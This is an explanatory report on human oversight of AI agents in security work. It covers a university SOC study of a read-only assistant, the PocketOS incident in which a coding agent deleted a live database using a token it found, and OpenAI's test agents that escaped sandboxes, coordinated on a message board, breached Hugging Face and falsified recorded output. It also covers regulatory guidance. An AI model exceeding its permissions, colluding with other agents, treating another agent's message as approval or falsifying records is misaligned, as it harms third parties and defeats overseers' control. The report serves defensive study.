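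The board should also revisit a tier after a wrongful containment, a missed attack or a major change to the network, and repeat the reversal drill each time. It should be wary of promoting an action after only a short run of successes. If a SOC contains 20 machines in a year without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 containments without an error. Few organisations will have that many of their own, so before dropping the approver for central servers, they would need to test with staged attacks and harmless look-alikes, or pool records with similar organisations.

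## An AI assistant in a university security operations centre

Automatic containment takes over the last step of an investigation, whereas an AI agent can gather evidence and draft a verdict, leaving every critical action to a person. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe 14 months of fieldwork with such an agent in the SOC of a large university. Such evidence is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found that only a small subset drew on working SOCs.

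Two doctoral students worked regular shifts in the SOC as tier-1 analysts. Most of their colleagues were also students, who spent 10 to 20 hours a week on real alerts. The researchers noticed that judging an alert took only a small part of the time. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another and waiting. The researchers built an agent, the Companion, to do this work and draft the report. They tried it on their own tickets first and opened it to experienced colleagues for the last four months.

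The Companion ran on language models inside the SOC, so no sensitive data left the university's network. It could use only a fixed set of read-only functions, such as retrieving a ticket or searching a log. It could not close a ticket or disable an account, so a failed run wasted some time but changed nothing. An analyst could still believe a wrong draft and close the ticket on a real attack.

### One alert, from ticket to closing report

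Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, trace an earlier version of the agent through a real alert from 19 November 2025. A university address had contacted an outside server, and the traffic matched a signature for SteamCleanup, a backdoor that lets an intruder control a machine remotely. The agent took five steps:

1. It searched the network logs and found the connections.
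2. It looked up the server on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security products. Of 95 products, 17 flagged the server's domain name and none flagged its numerical address.
3. It searched a second set of logs for the machine's internal address, which the alert did not give.
4. It checked which device had held that address at the time.
5. It looked up the device's registered owner.

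The draft report concluded that the machine was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and blocking the server.

The analyst then takes over and can open every query and raw response behind the draft, ask a follow-up question or rerun the investigation. They then file a closing report under their own name. For the later deployment, Banstola's team compared drafts with closing reports on 108 tickets that six analysts ran through the Companion between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of the analysts handled 100 of these tickets.

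### What analysts kept and what they struck out

Analysts reused at least some of the draft's text in 98 tickets (91%), and in 35 of those they filed the draft essentially word for word. They kept its verdict in 72 tickets (67%) and its recommended action in 74 (69%). In the other 34, they deleted the recommendation and filed the report with no action.

The 69% overstates the Companion's performance, because 38 of the 74 recommendations that analysts kept came from drafts that labelled the alert benign and so proposed no action. When the draft's verdict was uncertain or malicious, analysts kept the recommendation in only 36 of 70 tickets. In two of the tickets where they deleted it, somebody had already taken the recommended action.

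The paper gives most of the counts in the next table, and the rest follow from its totals.

| Verdict in the draft | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Nearly every change made the verdict milder. Analysts overturned none of the benign drafts, which is where any attack the AI missed would be. All 38 alerts may well have been harmless, since real attacks are rare. But nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so it is unknown whether the AI's verdicts or the analysts' were right. The analysts had also read the AI's draft before deciding, so their agreement is weak evidence that it was accurate.

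In the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign, analysts also deleted the draft's statement of uncertainty. They may have had good reason, but anyone who later reads the closed ticket will see a firm verdict and no sign of doubt. The Companion kept the original drafts, but only the researchers could see them, to protect the analysts who took part. A SOC that wants to audit such decisions would need to keep the draft with the ticket.

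In seven tickets, the AI's draft verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. In one, the AI was clearly wrong. It reported that a piece of malware was present on the machine, but the alert had only cited a VirusTotal page about that malware as background, and a search had found no matching activity on the machine. Banstola's team regard the other six as judgement calls. Four of these involved traffic that the firewall had already blocked, so the verdict mattered little.

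The Companion also once invented a suspicious domain name. In the draft it looked just like a name from a real lookup, and the analyst found out only by asking where it came from. This shows that one analyst was vigilant once, though Banstola and colleagues take it as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. The share of errors that analysts catch is unknown, because nobody knows how many they missed. Measuring it would mean planting known errors in drafts, much as airports insert fictional weapons into X-ray images.

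### What the analysts knew about tunnels

Fifteen of the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign came from the same detection rule. A machine on the university network had contacted a web address made of four common words joined by hyphens and ending in trycloudflare.com. The internet company Cloudflare provides such addresses for tunnels, which let people outside a network reach something running on a computer inside it. A student might use one to show a friend a half-finished website. Intruders also use them to send commands to hacked machines, and the alert named a group known to do this.

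The Companion's tools didn't show which kind of tunnel it was, so the draft's verdict was uncertain. The analysts knew that students run their own devices on this network and that a student setting up a tunnel is ordinary. Banstola's team describe the AI's problem as a missing prior, because the analysts knew the base rate but it wasn't recorded in any system the AI could search.

A base rate makes a harmless explanation likely, but it can't rule out an attack in a particular case. If one tunnel in 200 belonged to an intruder, an analyst who closed 15 of these alerts without looking would have a 93% chance of being right every time, and would learn nothing about how to spot the exception. It would help to know the device's owner, which the Companion could often look up, because a tunnel is ordinary on a student's own laptop but not on a payroll server.

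Other SOCs have the same difficulty. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One manager had used a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model what is normal, but a careless description can make it miss attacks. One university analyst told the Companion that everything under the university's domain was harmless, which would also cover a hacked university server. If an analyst put that into the agent's standing instructions, it would affect every later ticket.

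### Why screenshots changed adoption

At first the Companion reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. They put only three tickets through the system in more than four weeks. The researchers then added a browser that opened the page behind each lookup and attached a screenshot to the draft. The first ticket with screenshots dates from 28 May, and the other 104 followed in about nine weeks. Analysts kept at least some screenshots in 90% of these tickets.

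Banstola's team attribute the difference to where the evidence came from. A language model writes the draft's text and can make up a lookup result that reads exactly like a real one. The only way to check the result is to repeat the lookup, so the draft saves no work on that step. The screenshot came from separate software that had visited the original source, and the model could not forge it because it could produce only text.

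That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The median similarity between draft and closing report rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but the "before" group had only three tickets. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it names the same machines and addresses. The analysts also had another reason to want screenshots. They always attached them to their own reports, so with a text-only draft they still had to open every page. They may have preferred drafts with screenshots partly because these saved work, and attaching a screenshot without reading it does not verify anything.

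A screenshot also proves only what a page contained. In the case of the malware that was not on the machine, the Companion had looked up the sample on VirusTotal. A screenshot of that page would have been authentic, but it would not have shown whether the malware was on the machine. Screenshots also cannot reveal that the agent failed to make a lookup it should have made.

Still, evidence from the original source is better than an explanation, which is more text from the same model. Many of the practitioners Thurner's group interviewed wanted to see reasoning and sources. Others were sceptical, and one pointed out that a language model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which analysts made little use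 of a tool that explained its output, and became no more accurate with it.

The same design could support approval of critical actions. If an agent proposes disabling the backup account, the approver should see the original login records and the list of servers that use the account, both captured by software that the model does not control. The agent's statement that the account is compromised would not be enough. The consequence screen that Hossain's group tested worked on a similar principle.

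### Instructions that analysts wrote themselves

The Companion followed a system prompt, standing instructions that set the order of lookups, when to drop a line of inquiry and how to lay out the report. Analysts could edit the prompt, save several versions and switch between them. They rarely corrected the Companion in conversation, and sent it a message after the opening request in only 17 of the 108 tickets. Mostly they edited the prompt, or simply accepted or rejected the draft.

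| System prompt | Tickets | Median similarity of draft and closing report |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Default with a revised layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

The researchers' revision of the default prompt changed only the report's layout, yet analysts reused its drafts almost as much as those produced with their own instructions. This suggests that much of the reuse depended on whether the report looked the way the analyst wanted rather than on better investigation. The groups are not strictly comparable, because analysts chose their own prompts and the revised default was introduced only in mid-July.

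Letting analysts adapt the agent clearly helped it fit into their work. Hahn's group had a similar experience in the SOC of a multinational company, where two researchers spent six months building tools with the analysts, who went from scepticism to sustained use. (Two of the researchers, Lende and Ou, worked on both studies.)

But the instructions that control the report's layout also control when the agent stops investigating. An analyst who shortens them to get a quicker report could accidentally remove a check. A SOC could let analysts change the layout freely but require a colleague to approve changes to how the agent investigates. One of Thurner's interviewees described a similar rule for response playbooks, which at least two people must agree on before release.

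### How much time the Companion saved

Banstola's team estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. They measured how long tickets took with the Companion, but relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took manually.

| Analyst | Median with the Companion | Own estimate for manual work |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 min | 10–20 min |
| A3 | 7.6 min | About 15 min, up to an hour for something new |
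| A5 | 20.6 min | 8 min for routine tickets, 20–30 min for complex ones |

The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate the effort. But the analysts chose which tickets to bring to the Companion and may have picked those it handled well. A5 reported saving ten minutes a ticket, but A5's figures show no clear saving.

In their earlier paper, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou did time manual work. The two researchers processed eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and reported a saving of about 40%. The order mattered a lot, because a researcher seeing a ticket for the second time already knows the answer. The agent saved 56% when the researcher had worked the ticket by hand first, but only 4% when the agent went first. A fairer comparison uses only the first time each ticket was processed, which took about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, a saving of 37%.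 That falls within the later estimate, but it rests on four tickets in each group, timed by the people who built the tool.

### What analysts ask a language model for

The university analysts mostly took the AI's facts and made the decision themselves. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of a simpler tool, found something similar. It analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, sent to the language model GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mainly wanted help interpreting commands and other raw data, or wording their reports. Only 4% of requests asked for a direct answer, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. Singh's group therefore recommend that investigation tools present evidence before recommendations.

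The 4% may reflect the tool as much as the analysts. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems, and the analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it was poorly placed to judge an alert. The Companion could search the logs, and it drafted a verdict every time, whether or not the analyst wanted one. The eSentire records contain the analysts' questions but not what they did with the answers. In *AI cybersecurity study*, CSIRO, the Australian science agency that ran the research, announced a follow-up that would use two years of data and ask analysts about their experience.

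Thurner's interviewees were less confident that people would keep making their own decisions. Almost all rated over-reliance, which includes automation bias, as the most serious risk. A few admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager said that people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip another, until the model is making decisions and nobody has noticed. The interviewees were volunteers with an interest in language models, and most worked in Western Europe.

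A majority also wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. The Companion did roughly that, rating 70 of 108 tickets as uncertain or malicious. The analysts closed 33 of those 70 as benign. Such caution helps only if the analyst looks at each case afresh.

### Whether a person and an AI do better together

None of these field studies compared the analyst alone, the AI alone and the two together on alerts with known answers, but researchers in other fields have often made this comparison. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments. On average, the pair did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, MIT Sloan reports. Pairs tended to fall short on decisions and showed more promise on creative tasks. They also did better where people alone outperformed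 the AI, perhaps because someone who is good at a task can tell when to ignore advice.

The university results loosely fit this pattern, since drafting a report is closer to creating something and giving a verdict is making a decision. But the meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library, and so predates agents that can search a SOC's logs.

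A later experiment, reported in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), tested security tasks directly. In it, 34 people judged e-mails and 24 judged samples of network traffic, partly alone and partly with a language model. None of the 24 was a professional analyst. The F1 score in the table combines the catch rate with precision and is low if either is low.

| | Model alone | Person alone | Person with model |
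|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing: catch rate | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Phishing: precision | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Phishing: F1 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Intrusion: catch rate | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| Intrusion: precision | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Intrusion: F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The human and the model together had higher F1 scores than either alone on both tasks. But the model alone caught more phishing e-mails and raised no false alarms about intrusions, so the better choice depends on which kind of error does more harm.

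The experiment was also very small. Each person judged three e-mails alone and three with the model, or two traffic samples alone and two with it. The model's own scores are those it would get if it caught all three phishing e-mails with two false alarms, and caught one of two intrusions, so one different answer would have changed them considerably. In the intrusion task, everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

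Across the two tasks, people corrected a wrong answer after good advice 28 times, gave up a right answer after bad advice 8 times, and ignored good advice 14 times. In the phishing task, confident wording made the odds that someone would follow the model's advice almost five times higher. People tended to accept confident advice even when it was wrong.

The university's acceptance figures need careful interpretation. Analysts deleted the recommended action from 60% of the drafts labelled uncertain but only 33% of those labelled malicious, so a developer could probably raise the acceptance rate by making the drafts sound more certain, without making any verdict more accurate.

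Inexperienced analysts may be more at risk. The SOC's managers gave the Companion only to people they considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months, to reduce the chance that wrong information would go unnoticed. How novices would have performed with it is unknown.

Whether a pair can outperform its better member also depends on who makes the final decision. If either member can stop an action, together they catch at least as much as the better one alone, though their false alarms add up. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, this arrangement would have stopped only a slightly larger share of dangerous commands than the classifier alone. At the university, the analyst decided after reading the AI's advice, so a correct warning had no effect if the analyst dismissed it. A SOC could keep some of the first arrangement's protection by requiring a second person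 to review any ticket that the AI labelled malicious but the analyst closed as benign. At the university, that would have meant seven extra reviews in three months.

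## Two incidents of 2026 in which agents acted before anyone could stop them

Unlike the university's read-only Companion, some agents can delete data or reach outside networks by themselves. In April 2026, a coding agent erased a small company's live database in about nine seconds. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were responsible.

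### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion of its database to 24 April. Most of what is known comes from a post that the founder, Jer Crane, published the next day, which NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) summarises. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage area at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

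To do this, the agent searched for an API token (a password that programs use) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave full access, including permission to delete volumes. With one command, the agent deleted the production database and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

PocketOS had written rules telling the agent not to delete anything without permission, but these were instructions to the model and could not block a command. Railway asked for no confirmation, and Crane complained that nobody had to type "DELETE", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. That check might not have helped, because an agent that can send a deletion command can also type the word. A confirmation request has to go to a person through a channel where the agent cannot answer it. The person also has to see that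 the volume holds live data, or they could easily assume, as the agent apparently did, that the deletion would affect only staging.

The newest surviving full backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and staff reconstructed the records from payment logs, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Crane wrote too soon after the deletion to know how much data PocketOS would eventually recover or what its suppliers would change.

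His account also comes from only one of the parties. He blames Cursor and Railway, but PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file and did not know where its backups were. The agent's much-quoted "confession" doesn't establish the cause either, because a language model asked to explain a failure will produce a plausible explanation that may be wrong.

A similar case drew wide attention in July 2025, when the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. In both cases, a written instruction was the main protection against deletion. Lemkin was luckier because a recoverable copy existed.

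### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI's agents attacked it while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were not supposed to give them open internet access. It left out many of the safeguards in its commercial products to measure what the models could do without them.

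The agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages, and attacked Hugging Face to get information that might help them pass the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

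The timeline below comes mainly from the incident report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Got around the block on internet access | An OpenAI team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software service | An alert reached on-call staff, who let the test continue |
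| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the break-in, took the service offline and revoked credentials |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access | OpenAI had just restarted its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
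| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses a language model to triage security signals. The link between several signals revealed the attack. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI made contact. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face says it detected the attack early the following week. The company has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

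OpenAI learned of its role while investigating an alert on 19 July about its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI made its involvement public the next day.

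### Why the earlier warnings did not lead to a stop

OpenAI had people on the loop, and they had three chances to intervene before the attack. One team noticed the internet access in late May, 46 days before the attack. On-call staff received the alert on 27 June, 14 days before it. They traced the activity to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop.

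A hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking, so the alert had an innocent explanation. This may be why the staff let the test run, although OpenAI has not published their reasoning. The university analysts faced the same difficulty with tunnel alerts. In OpenAI's case, the traffic did come from the test, but that did not mean the agents were staying within the test's limits.

On 5 July responders handled the break-in much as they would have handled a human intruder, by closing the flaw and removing the stolen access. But the leaders of the response did not grasp the significance of the message board, and OpenAI then restarted tests that gave the agents the same reason to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that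 agents discussed on the board during the incident. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

Asking staff to read more would have been impractical. The agents posted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One person spending ten seconds on each would need about 194 hours. METR's investigators had some 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded output. The falsifications METR saw were small tests, but a reviewer cannot rely on a record the agent can alter.

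OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI claims that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since some agents wrote openly that the attack was unauthorised. But OpenAI used lessons from this incident to improve its monitors for the investigation. If the current version includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one. An alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, which they did not do on 27 June.

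OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a better default than waiting for proof of danger, and on 27 June it would have left two weeks to spare. But 30 minutes is 200 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. Supervision after the fact can cut short an attack that lasts for days, but a safeguard must block an irreversible deletion before it starts.

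### Limits that do not depend on a reviewer's attention

Narrow credentials would have made the most difference at PocketOS. If the token had only allowed changes to web domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion. A token with a one-hour lifetime would probably have expired before the agent found it. Such limits worked in one part of the Hugging Face attack, where an agent obtained temporary credentials for a server but could not use them to read secrets elsewhere. They helped less inside OpenAI's network, because agents there gained the ability to issue themselves new administrator credentials.

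Narrowing tokens creates more administration and interrupts more work. Somebody has to find out what access each job needs, and a job fails when its token expires or is too narrow. The PocketOS incident began with a credential that did not work, so an organisation that narrows its tokens must also make sure the agent cannot find a more powerful one.

A nightly backup in another account would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have reduced the loss from three months of data to a day at most, provided the agent had no credentials for that account. An organisation that keeps such a backup has to pay for the extra storage, practise restoring from it, and protect a second copy of its customers' data. Backups would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, in which the main harm was unauthorised access. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical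 account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. The provider takes the data out of service at once but erases it only after a waiting period. PocketOS's customers ran into trouble the morning after the deletion, so a delay of 48 hours would have been enough. The delay has to apply to commands from software as well as to clicks on a website, and the agent must not be able to shorten it. The drawbacks are that the customer pays for storage it no longer wants, and personal data that somebody has asked the customer to erase is kept longer.

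Rate limits would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single command did the damage. They might have slowed OpenAI's agents, whose activity was heavy enough to crash an internal service on 4 July. But a limit on each agent would have missed much of that activity, because 70,000 messages and files spread over 1,200 agents come to about 58 each, or roughly 12 a day. The limit would have to cover all the agents together, and a tight one would also delay legitimate work when many agents run at once.

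A spending limit caps the computing power an agent can use on a task. According to OpenAI, agents that used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident, so a cap would probably have ended many of their runs earlier. But OpenAI was trying to find out the most its models could do, and a model that reaches the cap may look less capable than it is. Removing impossible tasks would have a smaller drawback, but people can't always tell in advance which tasks are impossible.

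A stop control has to run on systems that the agent cannot change. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had administrator access to a research cluster, so they could have interfered with any control that ran inside it. Stopping everything also took time. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. But on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version.

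OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by type of work, agent or task, and wants them to act automatically if nobody answers an alert. Pausing a test is easy to undo, so under the approval tiers described earlier, software can do it alone. False alarms would still waste expensive runs. A control that can halt a whole company's research is also an attractive target, so it needs strong protection. Such a control would have helped PocketOS only if it had triggered before the deletion command went out.

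The approval channel needs the same protection. One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although no person had approved anything. A system that requires approval should therefore verify who gave it rather than leave the agent to judge.

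Limits outside the agent can fail too. The agents escaped OpenAI's sandboxes through previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandboxes were allowed to use. OpenAI concluded that it needs several independent controls, so that one flaw is not enough for an escape. That makes an escape less likely, but every additional control needs maintenance, and any shared service can connect systems that appear separate.

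### What changed, and what nobody has confirmed

OpenAI says it has restricted internet access from its research systems, strengthened its sandboxes, and now requires monitoring of written reasoning in tests and reinforcement-learning runs where its more capable models use tools. It also paused some training, and acknowledges significant cost and delays to its research. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that let the agents in, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. SANS says Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure.

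Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

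The independent investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), covers the agents' behaviour and reasoning but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise or the planned remedies. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information, though METR took no payment and wrote that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The evidence for who noticed what before 7 July therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

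Hugging Face likewise determined the extent of the damage itself. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's report that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test. OpenAI adds that they downloaded four private code repositories. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early warnings, and nobody outside the company has tested whether its new 30-minute rule works.

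## What Five Eyes guidance recommends and the EU AI Act requires

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule for its own staff. For everyone else who runs AI agents, governments have begun to set out what a person should control. Cybersecurity agencies have published voluntary advice, and the European Union has passed the AI Act, which carries fines.

The most detailed advice comes from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Six agencies from these countries co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion.

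### Which actions the agencies want a person to approve

The agencies recommend that organisations prevent agents from taking any high-impact action without prior human approval. They also want a person to review or approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They advise quarantining requests to delete logs or audit records until a person approves them.

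One scenario in the Five Eyes guidance shows why logs get special treatment. An insider asks an agent that installs software updates to patch every machine and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Deleting the logs removes evidence that an investigator might need.

Another recommendation is to require more approval for riskier actions. Several agents must agree on a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action also needs a person's approval. An uncertain agent should stop and pass the matter to a human reviewer.

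The system's designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary rather than delegate that decision to the AI system. Claude Code's auto mode does not fit this recommendation neatly because, although Anthropic and its customers write the rules, a language model decides which commands fall under them.

The guidance doesn't define "high impact". Organisations are supposed to classify actions themselves by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Disabling the backup account would surely qualify, but two reasonable SOCs could disagree about whether isolating a laptop does.

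The guidance's advice on human approval is in tension with its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out any agent that can disable accounts. Approval then makes most sense as a backstop for agents that exceed their assigned tasks, or for organisations that give agents riskier tasks than the agencies advise. The guidance also makes no exception for urgent containment. CISA's November alert, which includes preapproved containment actions, suggests one way to obtain approval before an attack.

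### Reversibility, workload and accountability

Besides using reversibility to classify actions, the agencies want people to be able to audit and reverse an agent's work after a task. They also recommend being able to roll an agent back to an earlier, well-behaved version. This is useful but limited, because rolling back an agent does not restore a database it has deleted. Until standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

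The guidance offers little advice on reviewer workload. The agencies acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring and that the agents' logs are often long and repetitive. They suggest better monitoring tools, automated analysis alongside human review, and prioritising high-risk incidents, including those where a reviewer refused an action. But they set no limit on how many requests one person should handle, and every checkpoint they recommend adds more requests. An organisation could follow the advice and still produce the approval fatigue that Anthropic found among its users.

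The Five Eyes guidance recommends regularly testing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human-in-the-loop processes. An organisation could use such tests to find out whether its reviewers catch problems.

Accountability is difficult when several agents share a task. If they jointly approve a wrong payment, each may have handled only part of the decision and kept a separate log. The agencies therefore recommend giving each agent a distinct identity, keeping a unified log, and preventing agents from writing to the logs. Policies should define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

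The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, turned this into a list of roles to assign to named people before deployment. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that an organisation should know who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. According to Security.NL's *Brits NCSC*, the NCSC says people always remain responsible for the decision to deploy an agent and for the consequences. Naming people in advance prevents confusion during an incident, but it does not give them the time or evidence to do the job.

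### Industrial plants and the NCSC's later advice

Nine agencies, including CISA and its German and Dutch counterparts, had already published advice on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is stricter about what AI may decide, concluding that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them.

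The guidance also covers operators in more detail. The agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when it fails, and that false alarms add to operators' mental load. They want operators to know how false alarms compare with the base rate of real ones, the same comparison that shows why most intrusion alerts are false. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against another source, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. In a SOC, the closest equivalent might be phoning the accountant to check whether an alert is real. If the AI's results fall below an agreed threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control.

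In August 2026 the NCSC issued interim advice on AI agents after several incidents of unsanctioned activity. The advice calls for human oversight of higher-risk activity, with a named person responsible, real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its access to the network and the model that runs it. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, adds that someone has to be able to do this "without a meeting".

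The advice begins with how much autonomy an agent needs, and sources again label the levels differently. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) appears to use "human on the loop" for an agent whose every step a person approves, which other sources call "in the loop". An organisation that uses the label in its policy should also state what happens when nobody responds to the agent.

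In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* that attackers' problems are largely technical while defenders' are political, because defenders have to avoid breaking the business they protect. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky ones, which often only advise a person. Chismon wants research that can prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk. For example, AI might analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route its clients use to connect, which would leave an approver with much less to guess.

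### Which security tools the AI Act covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes its human-oversight duties only on high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as water supply, electricity supply and digital infrastructure. But under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so recital 55 is strong guidance rather than an explicit exemption in the articles.

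A SOC tool that only detects and contains intrusions therefore probably falls outside this category. The word "solely" matters, because a tool that also regulates water pressure has a second purpose. The Act separately lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour as high-risk, which might cover security software that scores employees as possible insider threats.

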